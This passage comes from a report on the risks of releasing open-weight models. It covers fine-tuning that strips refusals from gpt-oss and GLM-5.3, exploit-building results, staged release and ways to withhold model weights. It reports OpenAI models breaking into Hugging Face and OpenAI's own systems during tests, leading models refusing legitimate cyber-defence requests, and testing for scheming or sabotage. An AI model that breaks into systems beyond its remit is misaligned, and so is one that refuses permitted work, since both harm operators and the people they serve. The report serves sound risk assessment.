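| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
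| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than the others |

The copy also remained below the human experts at finding errors in protocols, although OpenAI had made a particular effort to improve that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, contributed four more tests. The altered copies performed about as well as o3 on these tests on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

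Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, so much of the ability was already in the model. Wallace and colleagues didn't alter the three competing open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But most of the tests were harmless proxies for steps an attacker would find difficult, and several had margins of error of a few points.

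The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology text in several of gpt-oss's pretraining datasets, but not in those of o4-mini. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology, so halving the text had evidently made little difference. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

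This result is weak evidence against filtering in general, though Casper and colleagues cite it as a failure of filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* filter aimed to remove nearly all text on its subject, whereas training on half the usual amount of such text still exposes a model to most facts many times. OpenAI also removed some hazardous material outright, but didn't test what would happen if an attacker put it back.

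### Hacking results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. Training on 264 of them raised the model's score on a separate professional-level set by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, no model succeeded without hints.

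The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The browser hardly helped either, because the copy didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon. Repeated attempts would help, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could try that many times on a private copy of some software, but would probably be noticed doing so on someone else's live system.

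### From the results to a release

OpenAI found that the altered copies were on the whole no more capable than o3, which was itself below High, and only slightly more capable in biology than open-weight models that anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, though they didn't set out to make a final judgment of its risk.

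The first part may have left little room for error in biology. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High there, and the researchers acknowledge that larger datasets or better tools might have produced a more dangerous copy. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. Developers need to repeat a test like this for every new model, and its result can become outdated as attackers get better tools, even though the weights stay the same.

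### Few developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues looked for similar tests in the documentation of language models released between January and October 2025, taking the most-downloaded model from each of ten organisations. They found tests on altered copies for only one, gpt-oss. They found none for the image and video models they checked, which people commonly use to make deepfakes.

The count ends in October 2025, so it misses the much more capable open-weight models of 2026. Moonshot's October 2026 figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are not such a test, because they don't measure whether fine-tuning would restore the lost ability. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may also run tests without reporting them. They see little commercial incentive to work on safeguards for open-weight models, and note that some developers' legal terms discourage good-faith testing of safeguards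 by outsiders.

Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was among the nine models with no reported tests. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release.

### GLM-5.3

Between those two dates, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, these safeguards included refusal training and systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Of these measures, only the refusal training applies to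 downloaded copies.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives a fuller account. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but two simple techniques that left the weights unchanged got it to engage 64% and 92% of the time, and a copy altered to stop refusing engaged every time.

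On two of three sets of harmful requests, the alteration cut the refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while general scientific ability stayed roughly the same. Other people had posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web code. The model built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had given only to trusted partners that April, did so 56 times. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computer time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

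Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models that compete with Z.ai's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyber threats worse. On the other side, *Media Monitor* describes Jensen Huang as an advocate of more open American models. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that open-weight models run on.

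Evidence that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking also comes from sources other than Anthropic. Kumari reports that CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, about four months behind the best American models. Z.ai had claimed that the model scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

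How worrying GLM-5.3 looks depends on the comparison. Mythos Preview was five months old by then, and the best closed models had improved. With their safeguards off, they averaged 20 successes on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, had none in a joint US and UK test in July. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about five per 41. If the tests counted the same outcome, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3 and well behind the best closed models.

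In Anthropic's comparison, the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models. Outsiders can't alter Claude's weights, so the comparison accurately describes an attacker's situation today, but it doesn't show that Claude's refusals would survive if Anthropic published the weights.

GLM-5.3 is also a reason not to generalise from gpt-oss, whose hacking ability barely improved with extra training. According to CNA, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it for longer on more varied tasks. GLM-5.2 completed none of the 100 tasks that Anthropic drew from an internal hacking test, while GLM-5.3 completed 4% of them. That much training took a developer's resources, but the result shows that further training can make a published base model more capable than its first release suggests.

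### The marginal-risk argument

Even if an altered copy proves dangerous, the marginal risk of publishing the model may be low. In symbols:

marginal risk = W − B

W is the worst that attackers could do with the new model, and B is the worst they can do with what they already have. Nobody can put exact numbers on either, but the formula makes it easier to see where the argument is weak.

One weakness is that each release changes B. Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it raises the best available score on a test of dangerous ability by 3 points or less. After ten such releases, the score could be 30 points higher without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this in the study that helped justify releasing gpt-oss, and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Under the framework, developers should also review periodically whether to change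 the release threshold in light of the cumulative trend.

B also depends on which models a developer counts as available. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and about the same hacking ability as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. If developers of open-weight models use the newest closed models as the baseline, the limit on what they allow themselves to publish will rise every few months.

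Closed models are a poor baseline because their filters and monitoring limit misuse. Mythos 5 is barely usable as one, since only vetted organisations have access to it. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which in effect assumed that attackers could defeat all of o3's safeguards. If they couldn't, the baseline B was too high and the marginal risk looked smaller than it was.

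Supporters of open release reply that holding back one model changes little when equivalents exist. This is convincing if an equivalent can already be downloaded and really is as good, because the developer would then deny attackers almost nothing. However, two models with the same test scores can still differ in how often they make things up and how easy they are to run or fine-tune, and Wallace and colleagues list these among the things their comparison left out. By the same argument, users lose little when a developer holds back a model that has an equivalent, apart from some competition and choice.

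Pointing to an equivalent model is a much weaker reply when that model is only expected to appear. Anthropic says that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic has an interest in reporting a high figure, but even a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. In biology, where defences take years to develop, a short delay is probably worth less.

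### A lower threshold for open release

Developers of closed models often set a level of dangerous ability above which they require stronger safeguards or hold a model back. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai argues that this threshold should be lower for an open release, and bases the judgment on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and who oversees it. A company that hosts a model can control both to some extent, but it can't control what happens on other people's computers.
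- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever might cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer itself. An open release reaches all of them at once, and a professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the result for ordinary users.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can contribute to a harmful act, above all at the steps that would otherwise stop the attacker. For a hosted model, this means the ability of the whole system with its safeguards on. For an open-weight model, it means the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights.
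- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through secure software or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than the society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable two years later, after defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Open models can help defenders do this faster. But resilience differs between countries, and a developer can't publish weights only in the well-prepared ones.

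The framework applies the lower threshold to a model's ability as released. A developer that tests an altered copy has already accounted for what fine-tuning can add, so it shouldn't also lower the threshold for that reason. The developer still needs some extra margin because it can't monitor users or withdraw the model. OpenAI compared its altered copies with the High level from its general safety policy and didn't lower that threshold.

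The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk is acceptable even when someone removes the model's refusals or fine-tunes it for malicious use. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it gradually, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining option is to strengthen defences elsewhere.

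These considerations are sensible, but the list doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be or how to weigh the four dimensions against each other. Two developers could apply it honestly to the same test results and reach opposite decisions, and outsiders would struggle to show that either was wrong.

The framework also came from people with a stake in how others judged GLM-5.3. In August a Concordia AI researcher had praised Z.ai for publicly justifying a delayed release on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Three months later the framework presented that release as an example of choosing a suitable channel, with the weights published only after safety evaluations were complete. It doesn't discuss Anthropic's tests, in which the altered copy complied every time, or assign GLM-5.3 to a zone.

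## Releasing a model in stages

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends restricted access or a staged release for models in its yellow zone. OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019, when it spread GPT-2's release over almost nine months. Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release, described six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open.

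### The steps

In practice, a developer can choose from a few more steps than that. They differ in how much the developer can observe and whether it can reverse its decision.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | All use, if it keeps good records | Yes, unless the model has acted outside the company |
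| Vetted testers | Selected researchers and companies | Their requests and what they report | Yes |
| Hosted service | Any customer | Requests, answers and patterns across accounts | Yes, by limiting, changing or withdrawing the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers who want their own version | The same, plus training data and altered versions | Yes, because the altered versions stay on its servers |
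| Gated download | Approved applicants | Who received a copy, but not what they do with it | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Public weights | Anyone | Download counts and whatever people post | No |

Even internal use can have irreversible effects. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during internal tests. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that they also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and he concedes that the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems.

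*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning what people need to use a model once it is available. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $200,000, whereas using a hosted model takes only a web browser. A hosted service may therefore reach more unskilled misusers than the published weights of a very large model, at least until another company hosts those weights cheaply.

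A fine-tuning service comes closer to an open release, because customers can train the model on their own data. Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this step. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access, but argues that it is less risky than publishing the weights because the provider can monitor customers and cut them off.

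Casper and colleagues add that a developer doing a trial run before publishing a model's weights would normally not restrict what customers train on, since it wants to see how people will behave once the weights are public. Attackers would then have little reason to disguise their data. The developer learns more this way but also hosts some of the misuse it is trying to study.

Developers lose control of a model when they offer gated downloads, because approved researchers receive the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose such downloads for powerful models with clear scientific value. Only researchers with verified credentials would have access, under security rules like those of the UK Biobank, which shares health data. The report also suggests sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without obtaining its weights. A sandbox is less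 convenient, but the developer can close it. Thinking Machines similarly wants vetted safety researchers to examine a model's internals before publication, since much of what the field knows about how shallow refusals are came from studying open weights.

### Why waiting has value

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't recall an open one. Waiting therefore keeps both options available, and the developer may learn something in the meantime. A simple formula, which is only an illustration, gives the conditions under which the delay is worth it:

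gain from waiting = p · d · (L − B) − c

Here p is the probability that the model would do serious harm once public, L is the size of that harm, and B is the benefit of publishing the weights compared with continuing to host the model. The trial reveals the danger with probability d, and c is the loss from the delay. With probability p · d, the developer discovers a real danger in time, so it avoids L and gives up B. Otherwise it publishes anyway, and the trial's only effect is the loss c.

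Suppose p is 5%, L is 100, B is 10 and c is 1. If the trial has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, waiting gains 1.25. If the chance is 10%, waiting loses 0.55. A trial that can't reveal a danger is a poor reason to delay release, however serious the danger is.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It said it feared people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

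Before that last step, OpenAI shared the full model with four research groups under a legal agreement. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas studied bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

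The partners had confirmed that the model could be misused, but OpenAI published it anyway. It noted that the last increase in size had made the model's text only slightly more credible, an early version of the marginal-risk argument. It also said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. That was weak evidence that misuse wasn't happening, because people were already running the smaller versions on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't see how they were used.

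The delay also didn't stop others from building an equivalent. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI's final release, Brown University computer science graduates Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a replica of the full model. The replica took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to build. Replicating a leading model would cost far more today, but well-funded rivals now routinely build comparable models.

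Meta tried a gated download with LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights for non-commercial use, and Meta approved applications case by case. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take down copies but could not retrieve those people had already downloaded. In July 2023 it offered the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence.

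If a developer gives the weights to many approved recipients, they are only as secure as the least careful recipient keeps them. Gated release might work with a handful of institutions that keep the weights on secure machines, but that is much closer to a sandbox than to what Meta did. A licence also does little for a developer after a leak. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

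### What a trial can detect

How much a developer learns from a trial depends on how common the problem is. Suppose, as an illustration, that one user in 100,000 has both the skill and the intention to do serious harm with a model. If 10,000 randomly chosen users take part in a trial, the chance that it includes at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The developer would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of including a misuser, and it would also have to notice that person. If its monitoring detects misusers half the time, the chance that the 10,000-user trial reveals one falls to just under 5%.

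A trial without incidents can still miss rare misuse. If no incident occurs among n users, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. For 10,000 users this is 3 in 10,000, or 30 times the rate in the example. Z.ai's model *GLM-5.3* had 410,074 downloads in a month, according to its Hugging Face page. The number of users may differ, since one person can download a model many times and one copy can serve thousands. But 410,000 users would include about four capable misusers at the assumed rate.

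Real trials are probably worse at detecting misuse than trials with randomly chosen users would be. Vetting is meant to keep out people who would misuse the model, and anyone planning misuse who expects to have the weights within weeks has no reason to risk exposure on a monitored service.

Trials are much better at finding common failures. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 would appear about ten times among 10,000 users, and the chance of missing it completely is about 1 in 22,000. A trial should catch faults such as the excessive flattery that made OpenAI withdraw a version of GPT-4o, refusals of legitimate work, and crude tricks for getting around safeguards. For rare and determined misuse, a developer does better to have skilled testers act as attackers on an altered copy of the model than to wait for a real attacker to join the trial.

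### Hosted first, published later

Several developers have recently held back weights while they ran tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety, as Özcan and colleagues report. It released the model that August as gpt-oss. In July 2026, Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling model and previewed a lighter one, Inkling-Small, whose weights were to follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It had published Inkling-Small's weights by the end of the month.

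Thinking Machines also described what four vetted outside organisations found when it gave them early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested whether the model schemed, sabotaged work or recognised that it was being evaluated. None found that Inkling added meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models, and those that examined safeguards did not find them noticeably weaker. Versions that Thinking Machines had fine-tuned to stop refusing also gave no new help with weapons or hacking. This is more than most developers disclose, but the summary comes from the company that wanted to release the model, and Inkling was well short of the most capable models.

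The stakes were higher when Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August 2026. Z.ai wrote on the model's page that hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected" as the company scaled up training. It found this during the internal stage. The company does not appear to have published an account of what its security partners found during the delay.

Two weeks is also short for an outside evaluation. CAISI completed its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. By then, the findings could inform users and later policy but could not affect the release. A delay as long as GLM-5.3's would still have ended before the assessment was complete.

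By contrast, people were already using Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Z.ai then confirmed what it was and published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company can learn from an anonymous trial like this how a model performs in ordinary use. The trial is less useful for safety, since outside experts don't know which developer to contact or that a public release is coming.

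The clearest recent example of a stage changing a developer's plans involved a closed model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that internal tests of Astra, then in development, had shown large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that it could not rule out the "critical" level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed both the release and further development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

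### Giving defenders a head start

Delay can help even when a trial reveals nothing new, because defenders can use the time to prepare. In the formula this adds a term:

p · (1 − d) · r

This is the probability that the model is dangerous and the trial misses it, multiplied by r, the harm that defenders prevent by using the delay. If they don't use the delay, r is zero.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test of staged release so far. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, and in June it added about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

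Progress was much slower where volunteers had to make the repairs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects in which the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security specialists had checked 1,752 of those by 22 May, and 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

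In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its account. Anthropic had already said it was withholding details of unfixed flaws because publishing them would help attackers. It also expected many more fixes within the 90 days that finders usually wait before disclosing a flaw.

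Five months into the project, little had improved. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8% of the total. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. The ledger's total is close to Anthropic's earlier figure for open-source projects, so the count probably leaves out most of what partners fixed in their own products. The ledger also includes minor flaws that don't need urgent fixes. Even so, finding flaws early had provided much less protection than the headline figure of 10,000 suggests.

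Rivals may release similar models before the repairs are finished. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Glasswing began, and the model came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of building working attacks. Brockman complains that OpenAI restricted its strongest hacking abilities to trusted defenders, but other companies then published open-weight models a few months behind. In the formula, a rival's release lowers L, because much of the harm can then happen whether or not the first developer publishes. It may also raise c, because customers can go elsewhere. GLM-5.2 came out a day after Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 under the US order in June 2026, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

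Z.ai gave defenders an even shorter head start. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects by the time it announced GLM-5.3. The news site baeke.info (2026) found that only 53 were listed as disclosed and the rest were under embargo, with the weights due in two weeks. Z.ai may have privately told maintainers about many of the others, but if they needed the customary 90 days to fix the flaws, they had less than a sixth of that before anyone could download the model.

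A head start seems to work best when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it. In three weeks, business customers of an Anthropic security tool used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers repairing their own code. A developer planning to publish weights could therefore do more good by paying for repairs to shared software than by adding testers to report more flaws.

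Defenders also need a model that will help them. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for vetted security staff. Many of them had found that the leading models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators had the same problem the month before.

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so the industry as a whole already works a little like a staged release. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lead of about six months would give closed developers time to warn others about the danger of AI systems seizing control and to plan for it. This works only if those developers discover the problem in their own models and tell people about it, and somebody acts on the warning.

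### Who has to make the case

Özcan and colleagues would allow openness only in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open, while the most dangerous would go only to verified users or remain closed, and they accept that most of the world may never get access to some of them. They want government safety institutes to set common standards, because one company's restraint achieves little by itself. In their example, Anthropic had flagged its Opus 4 model in 2025 as potentially dangerous in areas such as biological weapons, while DeepSeek offered a model for download that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

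The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai leaves more decisions to the developer. It treats staged release, access for vetted researchers and controlled downloads as alternatives, and says developers often need to decide which channel to use rather than whether to release at all. It also recommends new tests whenever the form of release changes, so a model that was acceptable as a hosted service doesn't automatically qualify for download. Models well behind the best closed ones would need only light checks. The framework allows for developers reaching different conclusions about the same model.

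AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) starts from the opposite position. It argues that the risks of the newest models are always uncertain, so withholding models until their risks are clear would keep open models behind permanently and leave everyone else dependent on a few companies. It notes that OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and that Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future ones closed. The essay recommends that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

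The essay's warning about permanence is fair, and it applies to staged release whenever a developer doesn't say what would end a stage. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify the next step or how to measure whether society is ready. However, the essay's claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages is outdated. By August 2026, the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The leading open-weight model could also build working exploits by then.

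These proposals have more in common than their rhetoric suggests. AI Frontiers would accept a rule that developers obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document their decision. Such an evaluation is in effect a short stage with vetted testers. The proposals differ mainly on what should happen if the evaluation is inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights private, AI Frontiers would publish them, and the framework would let the developer decide.

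## Giving access to part of a model

Staged release determines when people get a model's weights. A developer can also give people more than chat access to a model without ever giving them full use of the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss several ways to do this as possible steps before an open release.

| Design | What the user holds | What the developer holds | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
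| Split deployment | Some of the model's layers | The other layers | Internal activity, for every token |
| Hardware locking | All the weights, in a form that only approved chips can use | The keys or the list of approved chips | A key or permission, perhaps only once |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data and the key to decrypt it | All the weights | Encrypted requests and answers |
| Deeper service access | Only the results | All the weights | Prompts or training data one way, answers or internal activity the other |

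### Splitting the layers

In split deployment, some of a model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest on a server, and the two machines exchange the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes such a system for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers. The user's computer turned text into numbers, ran the first two and last two layers, and turned the result back into text. A rented server ran the 28 layers in between. About 8 kilobytes per token crossed the network in each direction. The system was meant to keep the user's text private, but a developer could use the same layout to withhold the middle layers from users.

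Each generated token depends on the one before, so the two machines must exchange data for every token. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer:

1,000 × 0.05 s = 50 s

If the network adds 50 milliseconds per token, an AI agent that generates 100,000 tokens would lose 83 minutes to the delay. In Cunningham's test, each token took 120 milliseconds, including 77 for the network. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take two minutes, while the user's own graphics card could have run the whole model in about 26 seconds. Guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one trip helped only a little, because the system accepted an average of 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip. At 1.25 tokens per trip, a 50-millisecond delay would add 40 seconds per 1,000 tokens instead of 50. The network takes up a smaller share of the time for larger models, because their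 layers take longer to run. Cunningham estimates 210 to 310 milliseconds per token for a model with 405 billion weights, including 80 for the network.

The user's text stays on the local machine, but whoever runs the server can recover much of it from the numbers the machine sends. Cunningham trained a small program to guess the tokens from those numbers. It got 59% right when the user's machine ran two layers before sending anything, and 35% when the machine ran eight. The test used only 221 tokens, and results varied by about 10 points between runs.

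These figures also assume that whoever runs the server doesn't have the user's layers. The model's developer does have them, and Cunningham cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that anyone with the full weights can reconstruct the user's exact text. Users could fine-tune their layers privately, but the study did not test how much that would help. Split deployment therefore gives customers little assured privacy from the company that trained the model.

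### Copying the hidden layers

The developer's main worry is that users will reconstruct the layers they don't have. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested this on models with up to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the hidden layers sat in secure hardware at the customer's site. An attacker in a split deployment would be in much the same position, holding the remaining weights and able to query the complete model. The researchers trained copies on 51,000 examples and tested them on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the copy's score as a share of the original's.

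| Model | Last layer hidden | First one or two layers hidden | Whole model hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding the last layer offered little protection, while hiding the first one or two layers worked about as well as hiding all of them. The remaining 22% or so overstates how much of the model's ability the copy kept, because several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and guessing earns points. The copy of Llama2-70B scored almost nothing in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge.

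Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a proof about an idealised model of infinite depth. In that model, an imperfect copy of an early enough layer makes the final output collapse, because every later layer works on the faulty result, but an imperfect copy of a late layer does not necessarily do so. More data didn't change the pattern. With 500,000 examples, the copy of Llama2-7B reached 96.9% when only the last layer was hidden, but 25.8% when the first was.

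A user who wants privacy needs to run the first layers locally, but developers would most like to hide those layers. A developer can release them if it hides nearly all the others. When Huang and colleagues exposed the first six layers, hid the rest and added noise to the output, copies of the model performed no better than when the whole model was hidden. But this left customers less of the model to adapt. When only the first layers were hidden, fine-tuning the rest gave results within 4% of those from fine-tuning the whole model.

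These results are encouraging for developers, but they come from one group that tested only a few kinds of attack. The largest model tested dates from 2023, and a rival company could collect far more than 500,000 examples. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers do not understand well how the difficulty of copying hidden layers depends on the model's size, its design, or which layers are hidden. Most earlier work on split models tried to protect the user's data instead of the weights. In the small models that researchers tested, attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden portion.

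### Locking a model to approved chips

With a hardware lock, the user gets all the weights, but the model works properly only on approved chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between hard locks, which stop the model from working on other chips, and soft locks, which make it slower or less accurate on them.

One kind of hard lock scrambles a model's weights, using a physical property of the chip as the key. One property is the number of clock cycles a graphics processor takes to do a series of additions. This gives a key of at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, which is very few for a cryptographic key. Two different Nvidia products, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same value. A stronger key comes from the pattern that appears in a chip's memory when the chip starts up. This pattern can differ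 even between chips of the same product.

With a soft lock, the developer trains the model to work well only in a format that approved chips handle efficiently. Other chips can imitate that format, but doing so roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Retraining removed some soft locks from image models in about five passes through the data, while others were still in place when the test ended.

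Clifford and colleagues tested the hard locks on a small image classifier with just over 10 million weights. They state that none of their locks provides security on its own, and they exclude attackers who have physical access to an approved chip. This is a large exclusion for a developer worried about its own customers, since every customer would have an approved chip.

Secure enclaves are meant to fill this gap. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory and detects interference. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which an enclave proves to a distant computer which program it is running. A developer could wait for this proof before sending the key that decrypts a model. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a prototype file format that keeps the weights encrypted until a remote key service approves the user. Encrypting the file alone isn't enough,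 because someone who controls an ordinary computer can read the weights from memory once the program has decrypted them.

Large models are hard to run in enclaves, which have limited memory and speed. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls running an entire leading model inside one impractical, so most designs protect the sensitive parts and leave the heavy calculation to an ordinary graphics processor. In the prototype described in *SecureInfer* (2025), the output closely matched the unprotected model's, but the enclave's memory limited how long and complex the input could be. *SLIM* found that earlier schemes with good security were slow because the graphics processor had to exchange data with the enclave so often, while the fast ones were insecure. Its own design reduces the number of exchanges.

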